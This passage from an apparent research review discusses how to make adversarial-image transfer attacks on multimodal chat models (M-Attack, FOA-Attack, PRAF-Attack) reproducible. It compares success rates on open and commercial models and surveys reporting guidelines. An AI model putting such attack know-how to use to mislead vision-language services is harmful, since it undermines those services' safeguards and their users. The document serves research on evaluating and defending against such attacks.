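
If a tester keeps an open model's weights and software and switches off random sampling, the same test should give nearly the same answers years later. Zhao and colleagues ran two open chat models this way, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, alongside their commercial targets.

When papers attack the same open model, their results can be compared without the target having changed between tests. IAU-FOA succeeded on 82.1% of pairs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and PRAF-Attack, in a paper from five months earlier, succeeded on 86.0%. Both teams attacked the same published model, so an unannounced update cannot explain the gap, but differences in the image pairs or the judging could. Both papers also ran M-Attack-v2, and comparing its success rate in each would show whether one test was easier. Shared baselines like this serve as a rough anchor set, though each team generates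 its own adversarial images.

Tests on open models are less realistic. An open model running on the tester's own machine has no hidden filter or unknown image compression, and its vision encoder may be closely related to a surrogate's. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), which introduced FOA-Attack, compared it with M-Attack on six open and five commercial models at a similarity cut-off of 0.3. M-Attack's success rates ranged from 50.3% to 89.8% on the open models and from 17.9% to 89.1% on the commercial ones, so the open results alone would not have shown how poorly it did on the most resistant services.

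Attack rankings carry over from open to commercial models better than success rates do, but not always. FOA-Attack beat M-Attack on all eleven models in that paper. When Zhao and colleagues compared the two on five newer commercial models with 1,000 pairs, FOA-Attack led on four of them. On GPT-6 Luna, FOA-Attack succeeded 24% of the time and M-Attack 32%, a gap of more than three standard errors regardless of how much their successes overlapped. Open models therefore give a stable comparison of two attacks, but only testing on the commercial service can show whether the comparison holds there.

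### Guidelines for research on hosted models

Researchers in software engineering and political science have written most of the recent advice on hosted models, and none of it deals specifically with adversarial images.

Making results comparable depends in large part on what authors report. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires authors to report their prompts and the model, version and configuration used with each. It also asks them to describe how they compared prompts and chose the final one. In a transfer test, the same disclosure would reveal settings tuned on the service under attack. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) treats requesting "gpt-4o" instead of a dated snapshot such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" as a defect in the program.

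*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found that researchers' shared code had become easier to run since 2023, while problems with access and versions had increased. It attributes these problems to the growing use of commercial APIs. It proposes that conferences award reproducibility badges only to authors who disclose the API version, access date and decoding parameters, and include at least one open model as a baseline.

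Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to define what a success rate is supposed to measure, to compare only rates that estimate the same thing, to check that the test material suits the purpose, and to report the judge's errors for each target and each attack. In their field, unsuitable material means "harmful" requests that break no rule. The equivalent in a transfer test is a photograph that the service misclassified before anyone altered it.

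*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends that authors run each task several times and report the variation, rather than expect a repeat study to produce identical outputs. A replication then succeeds if its result falls within a margin fixed in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original average. The three rates for M-Attack-v2 on GPT-6 Luna average about 69%, with a standard deviation of about nine points, so any result between roughly 50% and 88% would count as a success. A replication could therefore succeed even if the service had become much harder or easier to mislead. The rule becomes useful only after the original team has found out why its own runs differ.
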